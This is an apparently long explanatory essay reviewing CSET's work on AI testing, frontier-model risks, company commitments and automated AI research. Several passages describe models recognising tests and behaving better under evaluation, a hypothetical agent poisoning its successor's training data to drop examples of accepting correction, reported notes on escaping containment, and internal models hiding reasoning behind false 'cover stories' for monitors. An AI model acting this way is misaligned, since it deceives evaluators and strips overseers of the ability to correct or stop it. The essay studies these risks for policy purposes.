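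This can make the result of 300 clean trials almost worthless. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it can't recognize tests, its chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure is about 1 in 5 million. If it recognizes 99 percent of them, only about three of the 300 trials show how it behaves in real use, and its chance of a clean record rises to 86 percent. Even 3,000 trials would miss the problem about 22 percent of the time. If the agent recognizes every test, no number of trials will reveal the problem.

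CSET's explainer and its two articles on red-teaming attribute differences between a test and real use to evaluators choosing the wrong tasks or leaving out part of the system. They don't discuss the possibility that a model could recognize a test and behave differently, which can happen even when the tasks are well chosen. CSET did have contact with people who study this problem. Its March 2025 event, *What's Next for AI Red-Teaming?*, included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

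This makes much of CSET's advice more important. Failing a test is still a useful warning, although a model that treats the test as a game may behave worse than it would in real use. Small releases and repeated checks after deployment give evidence about real behavior that laboratory tests may no longer provide. But they are a poor way to discover failures that could kill people, because the first sign of trouble may be the disaster itself. Where such failures are possible, strict limits on what an agent can access protect people better than a clean test record, provided that the limits hold even when the agent tries to get around them. Red-team reports should also record any sign that the model knew it was being tested, which is not among the four items that Ji and Shea-Blymyer's interviewees agreed on.

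## What does CSET say about the risks of frontier models?

CSET's early work on safety was mostly about systems built for one job, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials had to consider language models that could translate, write software and solve math problems. Nobody could list every use of such a model in advance and test each one. In 2023 CSET began writing about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* (Toner, Ji and colleagues, 2023) defined their capabilities as "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". The set of frontier models therefore changes every few months, and a law that names a fixed amount of computing power soon covers the wrong models.

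### Six capabilities to look for

*Skating to Where the Puck is Going* came out of an online roundtable that CSET and Google DeepMind held in July 2023. Google DeepMind ran nine roundtables with outside groups that year, according to the company's *The Changing Landscape of AI*. *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), from the US national laboratory PNNL, lists the ten participants. Three came from CSET, three from Google DeepMind, and one each from Microsoft, PNNL, the British Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR. Four of the ten worked for companies with a commercial interest in the models.

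The participants broadly agreed that much more capable systems would arrive within a few years. They said developers were extending language models in five ways, and developers have since done all five: handling images and sound, using tools, planning further ahead, remembering more, and working with other AI systems.

CSET listed six capabilities that companies had begun to test for, without ranking them:

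- autonomous replication, meaning that a model can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges
- knowledge of how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- manipulating, persuading or deceiving people
- long-term planning and correcting its own errors
- situational awareness, meaning that a model understands how people develop, test and use it

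Weapons knowledge and hacking skill are dangerous mainly because people could misuse them. Deception could help a person commit fraud or help a model hide its behavior from its developers. Replication, planning and situational awareness matter most for loss of control, because a system would need them to keep running after people tried to stop it. The roundtable therefore covered loss of control at more length than Arnold and Toner's accident brief, which gave it one sentence. CSET noted that the themes did not necessarily reflect its own views or Google DeepMind's, so the report shows what CSET thought officials should hear about in 2023 but does not establish an institutional position.

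Muffett, who writes about information security, rejected some of the premises. He doubted that any knowledge is too dangerous to be on the internet, and argued that the real problem in cybersecurity is the weakness in a system, not the tool that exploits it. People could also be deceived before chatbots existed. These points are a good reason to measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, but they don't apply to replication or situational awareness, where the possible danger comes from the model itself.

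Several roundtable participants thought industry had too much of the responsibility for managing these risks. They wanted governments to hire enough technical staff to oversee audits, and to encourage or require companies to test their models and report dangerous capabilities. Governments could do this through purchasing rules, certification, or reduced liability for companies that disclose problems responsibly. PNNL compares the last idea to arrangements for disclosing software flaws, but adds that nobody yet knows how to patch an AI model the same way.

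CSET's *Summary of “Skating to Where the Puck is Going”* also recommends crisis plans for AI accidents and clear rules for warning the authorities and other developers about dangerous capabilities. Such rules could have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face dealt with an intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it.

After a series of workshops with CNAS in summer 2023, CSET judged that no proposal for regulating frontier AI was yet "shovel-ready" and warned that powerful companies might shape the rules to suit themselves.

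### Controlling what a model says, and what it does

In *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a December 2023 primer, CSET's Jessica Ji, Josh Goldstein and Andrew Lohn described four ways developers try to steer language models. Developers can remove harmful material from the training text, though there is far too much text for people to read. They can then train the model further on good answers that people have written. They can also train it on judgments of its answers by people or by another model that applies a written list of principles. Finally, they can filter what users type and what the model writes back.

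Each technique leaves gaps, so developers combine them. As with Lohn's camera and radar models, combining them helps less if the requests that get past one safeguard also get past the others. The primer is mostly about misuse and accidents, since it deals with harmful or false text that a person then reads.

An AI agent can cause harm without a person reading and acting on its output. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, an October 2024 report on a CSET workshop held that May, considers a system more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, and the more it plans and acts by itself. Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

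The workshop considered three kinds of response: better ways of measuring what agents can do, technical guardrails, and law. Law was the newest of these for CSET. If an agent signs a bad contract or damages someone's files, a court has to decide whether the user, the developer or some other company is responsible. Liability suits accidents and misuse best, because someone can pay for the damage afterward. It protects much less against an irreversible loss of control, although the prospect of a lawsuit may still make a developer more careful.

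### Promises that cost something

Most of these measures rely on developers to report honestly and keep their word. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examines how officials can tell whether a company or a rival government means what it says. Its answer is *costly signals*, an idea from the study of international relations, defined as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or monetary loss.

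A useful signal of caution has to cost a careless company more than a careful one. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $50 million to an AI company. A press release about safety costs almost nothing, so both kinds of company will issue one, and the public learns nothing from it. Now suppose a company could instead delay a model for six months of outside testing. A careful company would lose $20 million, because it would have spent much of that time testing anyway. A careless company that was ready to sell at once would lose $100 million. Waiting would leave the careful company $30 million ahead and the careless one $50 million behind, so only the careful one would wait. If waiting cost both companies $20 million, both would do it, and the public would again learn nothing.

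Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four kinds of signal, which differ in when the sender bears a burden and whether that burden depends on what the sender does later.

| Kind | How the sender pays | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to get the money back | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration of algorithms |
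| Installment costs | Later and repeatedly, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset the price | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

CSET's general definition of a costly signal fits tied hands best, since a government that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it backs down. In experiments on how people judge these signals, tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs were more convincing than a costless statement only when the cost was high.

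*Decoding Intentions* is mainly about the risk that governments will misunderstand each other and accidentally start a conflict. Two of its three case studies are about states. One covers military AI, and the other covers American support for "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy. Such support may unintentionally offend partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends practicing with signals in crisis exercises with allies and rivals.

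### OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's delay

The third case study, which caused the trouble, compared two companies' attempts to show a commitment to safety. OpenAI had published a *system card*, a document explaining how a system works, with its GPT-4 model. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought Anthropic's signal was stronger. They classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not expect to recover. Anthropic chose not to turn its technology into a product "to avoid stoking the flames of AI hype", according to a passage quoted by Orland (2023). OpenAI's system card had to compete with the effects of ChatGPT, whose release seemed to have set off "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere. They also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions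 of its data labelers, and how easily users got around its safeguards.

The comparison is reasonable, since waiting usually costs more than publishing a document, but outsiders can see a delay more easily than the reason for it. A company might also wait because its product isn't ready or it lacks computing power, and then the delay is little evidence of caution. Nobody outside Anthropic could calculate how much revenue it gave up. One such decision is modest evidence of how a company will behave when much more money is at stake.

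Anthropic later sent a similar signal. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking ability. It gave selected partners access so they could find and fix weaknesses first. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic had a reason beyond marketing to hold the model back. Still, the cost was limited, because calling a product too dangerous to sell can impress future customers, and two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards.

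### The quarrel on OpenAI's board

Toner had been a director of OpenAI since 2021. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman reprimanded Toner for the paper and told colleagues in an email that it was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, according to *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, Al-Sibai's summary of a New York Times report. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

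Accounts of what followed differ. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays an account from The New Yorker, in which Altman spoke to directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When the directors compared what he had told them, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting the idea. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports Toner's account that Altman lied to other directors to push her out while they were already discussing whether to fire him.

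On November 17, 2023, Toner, OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two other directors voted to remove Altman. Sutskever had disliked the paper. In sworn testimony two years later, he called its publication "not far from obviously inappropriate" and said he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had nevertheless written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He conceded that some of the memo's claims were based on secondhand information and that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

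His testimony makes it unlikely that the paper was the main cause of the firing, since a director who thought Toner had behaved badly still voted with her. Toner told a court in May 2026 that the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single event (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Her main example was that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

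The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), saw the paper as a pretext for removing Toner. Her removal would have left five directors, and Altman could then have used a majority of three to appoint allies. That explains why the quarrel mattered so much, but Altman and his ally Greg Brockman had only two votes. The third would probably have had to come from Sutskever, who was losing trust in Altman.

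Because Toner was a director of OpenAI, her criticism could hurt the company in ways that an outsider's couldn't, and Altman was right that regulators might notice it. But OpenAI's nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, and a researcher who may only praise a company is of little use as a judge of it. For CSET, the sounder objection is that a director of one company was comparing it with a rival. While questioning Sutskever, OpenAI's lawyer also brought up the marriage between Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of CSET's largest funder, Open Philanthropy. Nothing in the testimony shows that this influenced the paper, whose basic facts were public, but another author could have made the same comparison with fewer complications.

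What happened to OpenAI's board is a better test of the theory than either example in the paper. OpenAI had in effect tied its hands by giving a nonprofit board the power to fire its chief executive. When the board fired Altman, many employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. The commitment had looked binding on paper, but the company's staff and investors were able to undo it in a week. Writing in their own names in The Economist in 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives."

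### How well have company frameworks held?

Leading developers now make their main promises in *safety frameworks*, which describe the most serious risks from a company's models and the precautions it intends to take. By April 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all had one, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). The risks include misuse and AI that improves AI with little human help.

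In CSET's scheme, a framework ties a company's hands because breaking it damages the company's reputation. CDT (2025), a digital-rights group, explains that this may not be enough, since more capable models may earn more, which makes it more expensive to delay them to keep a promise. Suppose a company cares only about money, and breaking a promise would cost it $200 million in lost trust, while keeping the promise would delay a model by ten weeks. If the model would earn $10 million a week, the delay costs $100 million and the company keeps its promise. If the model would earn $50 million a week, the delay costs $500 million and the company breaks it.

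CDT gives the example of Google, which committed in 2023 to publish reports on all significant new public models and, according to the news site Transformer, failed to do so. Anthropic has since amended a core principle of its safety policy amid growing competition. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute responded that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", and that its policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors and misuse. Changing a policy openly is more honest than quietly ignoring it. But if a company can rewrite a commitment when it becomes burdensome, officials should treat it as little more than a statement of present intentions.

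The frameworks also have technical weaknesses. Tim Rudner, who co-wrote CSET's explainers, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which covers the unsolved parts of managing these risks. CSET's Kendrea Beers argued in *Beyond Corporate Promises* (2025) for government action to back up companies' pledges.

### Five plans and what they take for granted

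By 2025 officials had many proposals for governing AI. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) offered a way to compare them without saying which was best. They asked why each proposal would govern AI, what it would govern, who would do the governing, and how. They used the answers to identify the proposal's assumptions, meaning the conditions that must hold for it to work. For example, a proposal that requires companies to hire outside auditors assumes that enough competent auditors exist.

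They applied the method to five American proposals.

| Proposal | Main aim | Notable measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach to frontier risk (2023) | Manage catastrophic risks inside the company | A joint board with Microsoft to review releases |
| Zero Trust AI Governance, from three advocacy groups (2023) | Change companies' incentives and protect consumers | Bans on some uses; auditors with full access |
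| Frontier AI Regulation, by 24 scholars (2023) | Reduce severe risks to public safety | Safety standards; licenses for the riskiest models |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Prevent "critical harm" while supporting innovation | Civil liability; the ability to shut a model down completely |
| A framework from four US senators (2024) | Reduce the risk of weapons of mass destruction | Licenses based on tests; reports from sellers of computing power |

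All five plans assume that developers will share information and that workable standards for managing risk exist. Four assume that the government has the staff for technical work such as setting standards, and four rely on outside auditors. The plans agree much less about which techniques reduce risk. Narayanan and colleagues advise officials to work first on what several plans need, because it will be useful whichever plan is adopted. For example, Congress can pay for training auditors even if it can't decide between licenses and liability.

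This is sensible advice for a divided legislature, but the counts depend on the choice of plans. An assumption counted as shared even if it appeared in only two of the five plans, and leaving a subject out of a plan did not necessarily mean disagreement. The counts also don't measure how much damage a false assumption would do. For example, government staff could test some models themselves if there were too few auditors, but there may be no substitute for being able to shut down a dangerous model.

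Only SB 1047 assumed that developers could fully shut down a model and computing companies could completely cut off a customer. Narayanan and colleagues take this mainly as a sign of how much the bill's drafters emphasized computing power. They don't consider whether a model might resist a shutdown or whether copies could keep running elsewhere.

Most of the plans warn of catastrophe, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this probably reflects fears about malicious people, which would make misuse the main concern. But by their own summaries, three of the five plans dealt with loss of control in some form: OpenAI planned to test for power-seeking, the scholars wanted to assess whether people could control a model, and SB 1047 covered mass-casualty crimes by a model acting without human oversight. Grouping loss of control with weapons under "severe catastrophic risks" hides an important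 disagreement, because keeping weapons knowledge out of a model does little to make the model easier to stop.

### The executive order of June 2026

The US government has so far done less than most of these plans would require. The voluntary program in the June 2026 executive order follows part of the 2023 roundtable's advice by giving officials access to models before the public uses them, but it leaves out the stronger options of mandatory reporting and enforcement. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, a company that joins accepts some cost, because officials may find faults it would rather keep quiet. But companies can legally stay out, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

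Secrecy makes the program's value harder to judge. In August 2026 Semafor pointed out that governments don't use secret methods to test new medicines or car safety, and argued that secret tests of AI models won't inspire confidence. It added that the deeper problem is immaturity, since nobody yet knows whether people can completely control large language models. As with red-teaming reports, some details should stay secret, but the government could publish which kinds of danger it tests for, which companies take part, and whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

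Early access also does little about models that a company uses but never sells. After the attack on Hugging Face, Toner argued in a Fortune op-ed that oversight must extend beyond pre-release tests to the advanced systems companies run internally, according to CSET. This was her own view, not an institutional finding, but the order does have this gap, and the EU's reporting rules have a similar one. A program built around releases might not have covered the unreleased model behind that attack, even if OpenAI had taken part.

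## What does CSET say about AI that builds AI?

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, and one of the main uses is to help build the next model. CSET's principal work on this practice is *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), which reports on a workshop CSET held in July 2025. It deals with loss of control more directly than CSET's earlier publications on accidents, incidents, testing and military AI.

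CSET writes about *automated AI research*, the use of AI to speed up the research and engineering that improve AI. The definition covers everything from a programmer letting a chatbot fix a bug to *full automation*, in which AI systems run the whole process. As early as 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

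### The workshop and its five findings

The closed-door workshop lasted a day and a half and included participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofit groups. Some of them disagree sharply about where AI is going. Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which rapid progress leads to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans in every domain. Sayash Kapoor co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts slower progress. Larsen, but not Kapoor, helped write CSET's report, which adapts two of its diagrams from one of Kapoor's posts.

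The report has five main findings:

- Automated AI research could cause "major strategic surprise", so governments should prepare now.
- Leading companies already use AI to speed up their research, often with models they haven't released.
- Experts disagree about how fast and how important automation will be, and new data may not settle the matter.
- Better indicators of progress would still be valuable.
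- Well-designed transparency measures could supply them. At present, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

The workshop report records participants' opinions and contains no measurements. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible, which is a weak claim, but differed widely on how likely it is. Toner and colleagues don't say how many people held each view.

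The evidence from inside companies was mostly anecdotal. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours. An employee of an AI company had used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. These anecdotes show that AI is being used for this work, but they are little evidence of the overall pace, because people tend to pick tasks that the model does well. The report also cites a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

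### Two routes to danger

Toner and colleagues describe two ways automation could make AI more dangerous. Both come from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which came out of an earlier two-day workshop with 20 participants.

One risk is that people may understand less of the research. By October 2026, each OpenAI researcher ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only reviewing that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. Competition makes this worse, because a company that stops to check everything may fall behind one that doesn't.

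People may also have less time to react. Suppose a government needs 18 months to write a safety standard. If a new generation of models arrives every 12 months, the standard will be one and a half generations out of date when it appears, compared with four and a half if a new generation arrives every four months. Executives and researchers trying to notice a dangerous capability before someone misuses it face the same problem.

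Several participants also raised the possibility of *misaligned* systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't want. Such goals might emerge by accident in training, or a malicious person might put them there. Toner and colleagues write that a misaligned agent could "hypothetically" redirect the research process toward its own goals, but they don't explain how.

Suppose an agent has learned in training to avoid being shut down, and its developers ask it to prepare training examples for its successor. It could leave out examples in which a model accepts correction. This would be data poisoning, like the attacks Lohn described, except that the attacker would be the developer's own research assistant. Reviewers who see only a summary of the data probably won't notice. If research is moving fast, the successor may be preparing data for the next model before anyone tests for the problem.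 Weak oversight and fast research would therefore help a misaligned system more together than either would alone.

There are some early warning signs, but none shows that a model has altered its successor. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a report that an OpenAI model left notes for future models on how to escape containment, though the location and contents of the notes are unclear. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. CSET has separately published an explainer on AI control, which covers ways to get useful work from AI systems that may misbehave.

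### Four models of progress

Participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. The report sets out four.

In the *explosion* model, AI takes over a growing share of the research. At first it makes the work perhaps 20 percent more productive, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times. Some tasks are hard to automate for a while, but faster progress soon makes it possible to automate them too. Human involvement and understanding fall toward zero.

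In the *fizzle* model, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but the results don't improve AI enough to keep the process going, and capabilities level off fairly early.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which grows faster, the speed of research or its difficulty. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, while the next generation takes 1.5 times as much research to build. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that 6.75. The total never reaches 48 months, however many generations follow, so progress would become extremely fast within four years unless something else got in the way. If each generation instead takes three times as much research as the last, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the work.

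The third model borrows *Amdahl's law* from computer science, which describes how the slowest parts of a process limit the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Human work now takes up most of the schedule, so speeding up the automated part again saves very little time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never be more than five times faster. In this model, AI research advances at a manageable pace, with people closely involved.

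In the *expanding pie* model, new kinds of human work keep appearing. For example, when agents can run thousands of experiments, people have to invent ways to tell real improvements from reward hacking. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

These models matter for loss of control because they imply different amounts of human involvement. Under Amdahl's law or the expanding pie, companies keep people in the process because they need them. In an explosion, companies would have to choose to keep people involved, which would slow the research. The fizzle model also carries risk, because AI may be doing most of the research by the time capabilities level off, so people could lose their understanding of it.

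Small differences in assumptions also lead to very different forecasts. Anthropic estimated that AI would double its overall pace of progress only if staff productivity gains were roughly ten times larger than those it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean about a 40-fold acceleration of labor and suggests that about fivefold would be enough. In Amdahl's formula, a small difference in the share of work being accelerated is enough to produce this gap. A fivefold acceleration doubles the pace if it applies to 62.5 percent of the work, and a 40-fold acceleration does so if it applies to about 51 percent. Nobody has measured that share precisely enough to choose between the two figures.

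For the same reason, a large increase in code output may not mean an equally large increase in finished projects. If programming takes half of a team's time and every project still needs the other work, instant programming would at most double the number of projects the team finishes. Kwa, a METR researcher, has applied this kind of bottleneck reasoning to Anthropic's reported code output, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

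### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues doubt that data will show in advance which model is right, because people on each side can explain away evidence against them. In 2025, AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that engineers would soon fix. One side could see rapid automation of coding as the start of an explosion, while the other could conclude only that coding is unusually easy to specify and check, and that progress will stall.

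Evidence can separate two views only if they predict different things. Suppose an official thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, there is a 90 percent chance that agents will do most coding by a certain date, and if it is slow, the chance is 80 percent. If agents are doing most coding by then, the official should raise the probability of fast progress only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose instead that agents run a successful research program for several months without help, which was 60 percent likely if progress is fast but only 10 percent likely if it is slow. The official should then raise the probability of fast progress from 50 to 86 percent. But this more informative evidence may arrive only when automation is nearly complete.

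Events in November 2026 largely support CSET on this. After METR published a study of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) saw no clear bottlenecks and wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Twelve days later, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI was far behind influential forecasts. At an 80 percent success rate, benchmark extrapolations predicted that agents could handle tasks 33 times longer than they handled inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google.

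Mowshowitz and Naam looked at different things, so both sets of figures could be right. Models can improve twice as fast on well-defined tasks while still failing at long, messy ones. But Naam's comparison also suggests that CSET was slightly too pessimistic about what evidence can show. Almost any result can fit a general outlook. Officials could learn more from future data if they first asked experts on both sides to commit to forecasts with a number and a date, which can be proved wrong.

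Participants also disagreed about what happens outside AI companies. Some thought that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at almost everything. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could run a factory or discover a drug. In that case, large effects elsewhere would come later than automation inside companies, which would give governments some time. Unreleased models have since produced mathematical proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, which show that their abilities extend well beyond coding. But the proofs are weaker evidence about biology or manufacturing, because mathematics needs no laboratory and a computer can often check the result.

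### A ladder of tasks and a list of indicators

CSET still thinks data are worth collecting. It arranges research tasks on a ladder, roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest.

| Rung | Examples | Benchmarks CSET knew of |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware engineering | Coding, debugging, managing computer clusters, chip design | Several |
| Conducting experiments | Setting up experiments, gathering and analyzing data | A few |
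| Ideation | Proposing experiments and drawing conclusions | None |
| Strategy and leadership | Setting directions and priorities | None |

Full automation requires all four rungs, but there may be little sign of progress on the top ones until shortly before it happens. CSET therefore suggests watching how quickly AI moves from each rung to the next.

Benchmarks are one of three kinds of indicator in the report. They can give early warning, since AI has to be able to do a task before companies rely on it, but they don't reflect real working conditions. A second kind measures broad abilities, such as completing long tasks, handling "messy" ones with vague goals, and learning new skills on the job. The third is information from inside companies, including how they spend their research money, whom they hire, what they delegate to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public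 ones. It reflects real use but may arrive late, and companies may not want to share it.

CSET marked three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of research progress, and researchers' impressions.

### What companies have disclosed since

Since January 2026, companies have published much more than CSET had to work with. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, covers how the company's researchers use agents, and OpenAI released more figures in November. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. The figures match CSET's list fairly well, but each has an important limit.

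| CSET's indicator | What the companies reported | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of delegated tasks | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March | Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated |
| Work that AI leads | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | People supervised, and Claude supplied some of the ratings |
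| Spending | The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October | The figure uses list prices and measures use, not results |
| Kinds of tasks | High-level planning was a minimal part of agents' output at OpenAI | A short plan can matter more than a long program |
| Researchers' impressions | OpenAI staff criticized agents' research judgment | Staff can misjudge how much AI helps them |

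News reports have sometimes overstated what these numbers show. In August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful, but Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output. OpenAI also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

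Results from OpenAI's agents don't neatly follow the order of CSET's ladder. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Monitoring a run is closer to conducting experiments, which CSET places above coding. CSET did warn that the rungs overlap in difficulty, but that overlap makes the speed of progress up the ladder less useful for forecasting. A company could automate much of the second rung while people were still doing difficult work on the first.

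Ideas are the more important test, because they belong to the upper half of the ladder. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that AI has begun to contribute ideas, though people still decide which ones to pursue.

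### A doubling, with the evidence blacked out

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the benchmark result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

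The speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, according to Globaia's summary of the findings. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. A doubling at this stage is consistent with all four of CSET's models. Even under Amdahl's law, a company could double its pace by completely automating half of the work.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That motive is commercial, but it is also a reasonable safety concern, since publishing methods for faster research could intensify the race that CSET worries about.

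Anthropic's public account was also less alarming than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both statements can be true, but an official who read only the public one would have missed how close the company was to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

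In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. CSET rated researchers' impressions as one of the most useful indicators but warned that they sometimes mislead, and the survey is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

### Models that outsiders can't use

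CSET expected that companies might keep their best models to themselves for longer if those models gave them an advantage in research. Something like this has happened at OpenAI. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the company's head of Codex, who said Astra was probably its biggest competitive advantage before general release and let it move some plans forward by six months. OpenAI's data show a steep rise in spending on agents from late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that employees gained access to Astra then.

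By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources Mills consulted. The companies' staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. The main reason Mills gives is fear that the companies can't make the models safe enough to release, rather than a wish for a research advantage. The gap between unreleased and public models is therefore an ambiguous indicator. It can grow because research has sped up, because a company is guarding an advantage, or because it is being careful. An official would need to know why a model is unreleased as well as how capable it is.

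The length of the delay is also a poor measure of the gap. If a company keeps a model private for six months, the public is six months of progress behind at the old pace of research, but a year behind at that pace if research has become twice as fast. Public benchmarks may not reveal this either. Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores have risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This is evidence against a recent acceleration among released models, but it can't rule out a faster pace inside companies.

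An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". This is especially true of a research model, which may be writing the code that trains or monitors other models. CSET recommends that companies explicitly cover internal use in their risk management, and that officials who draft AI laws consider doing the same.

### Who should be told, and how much

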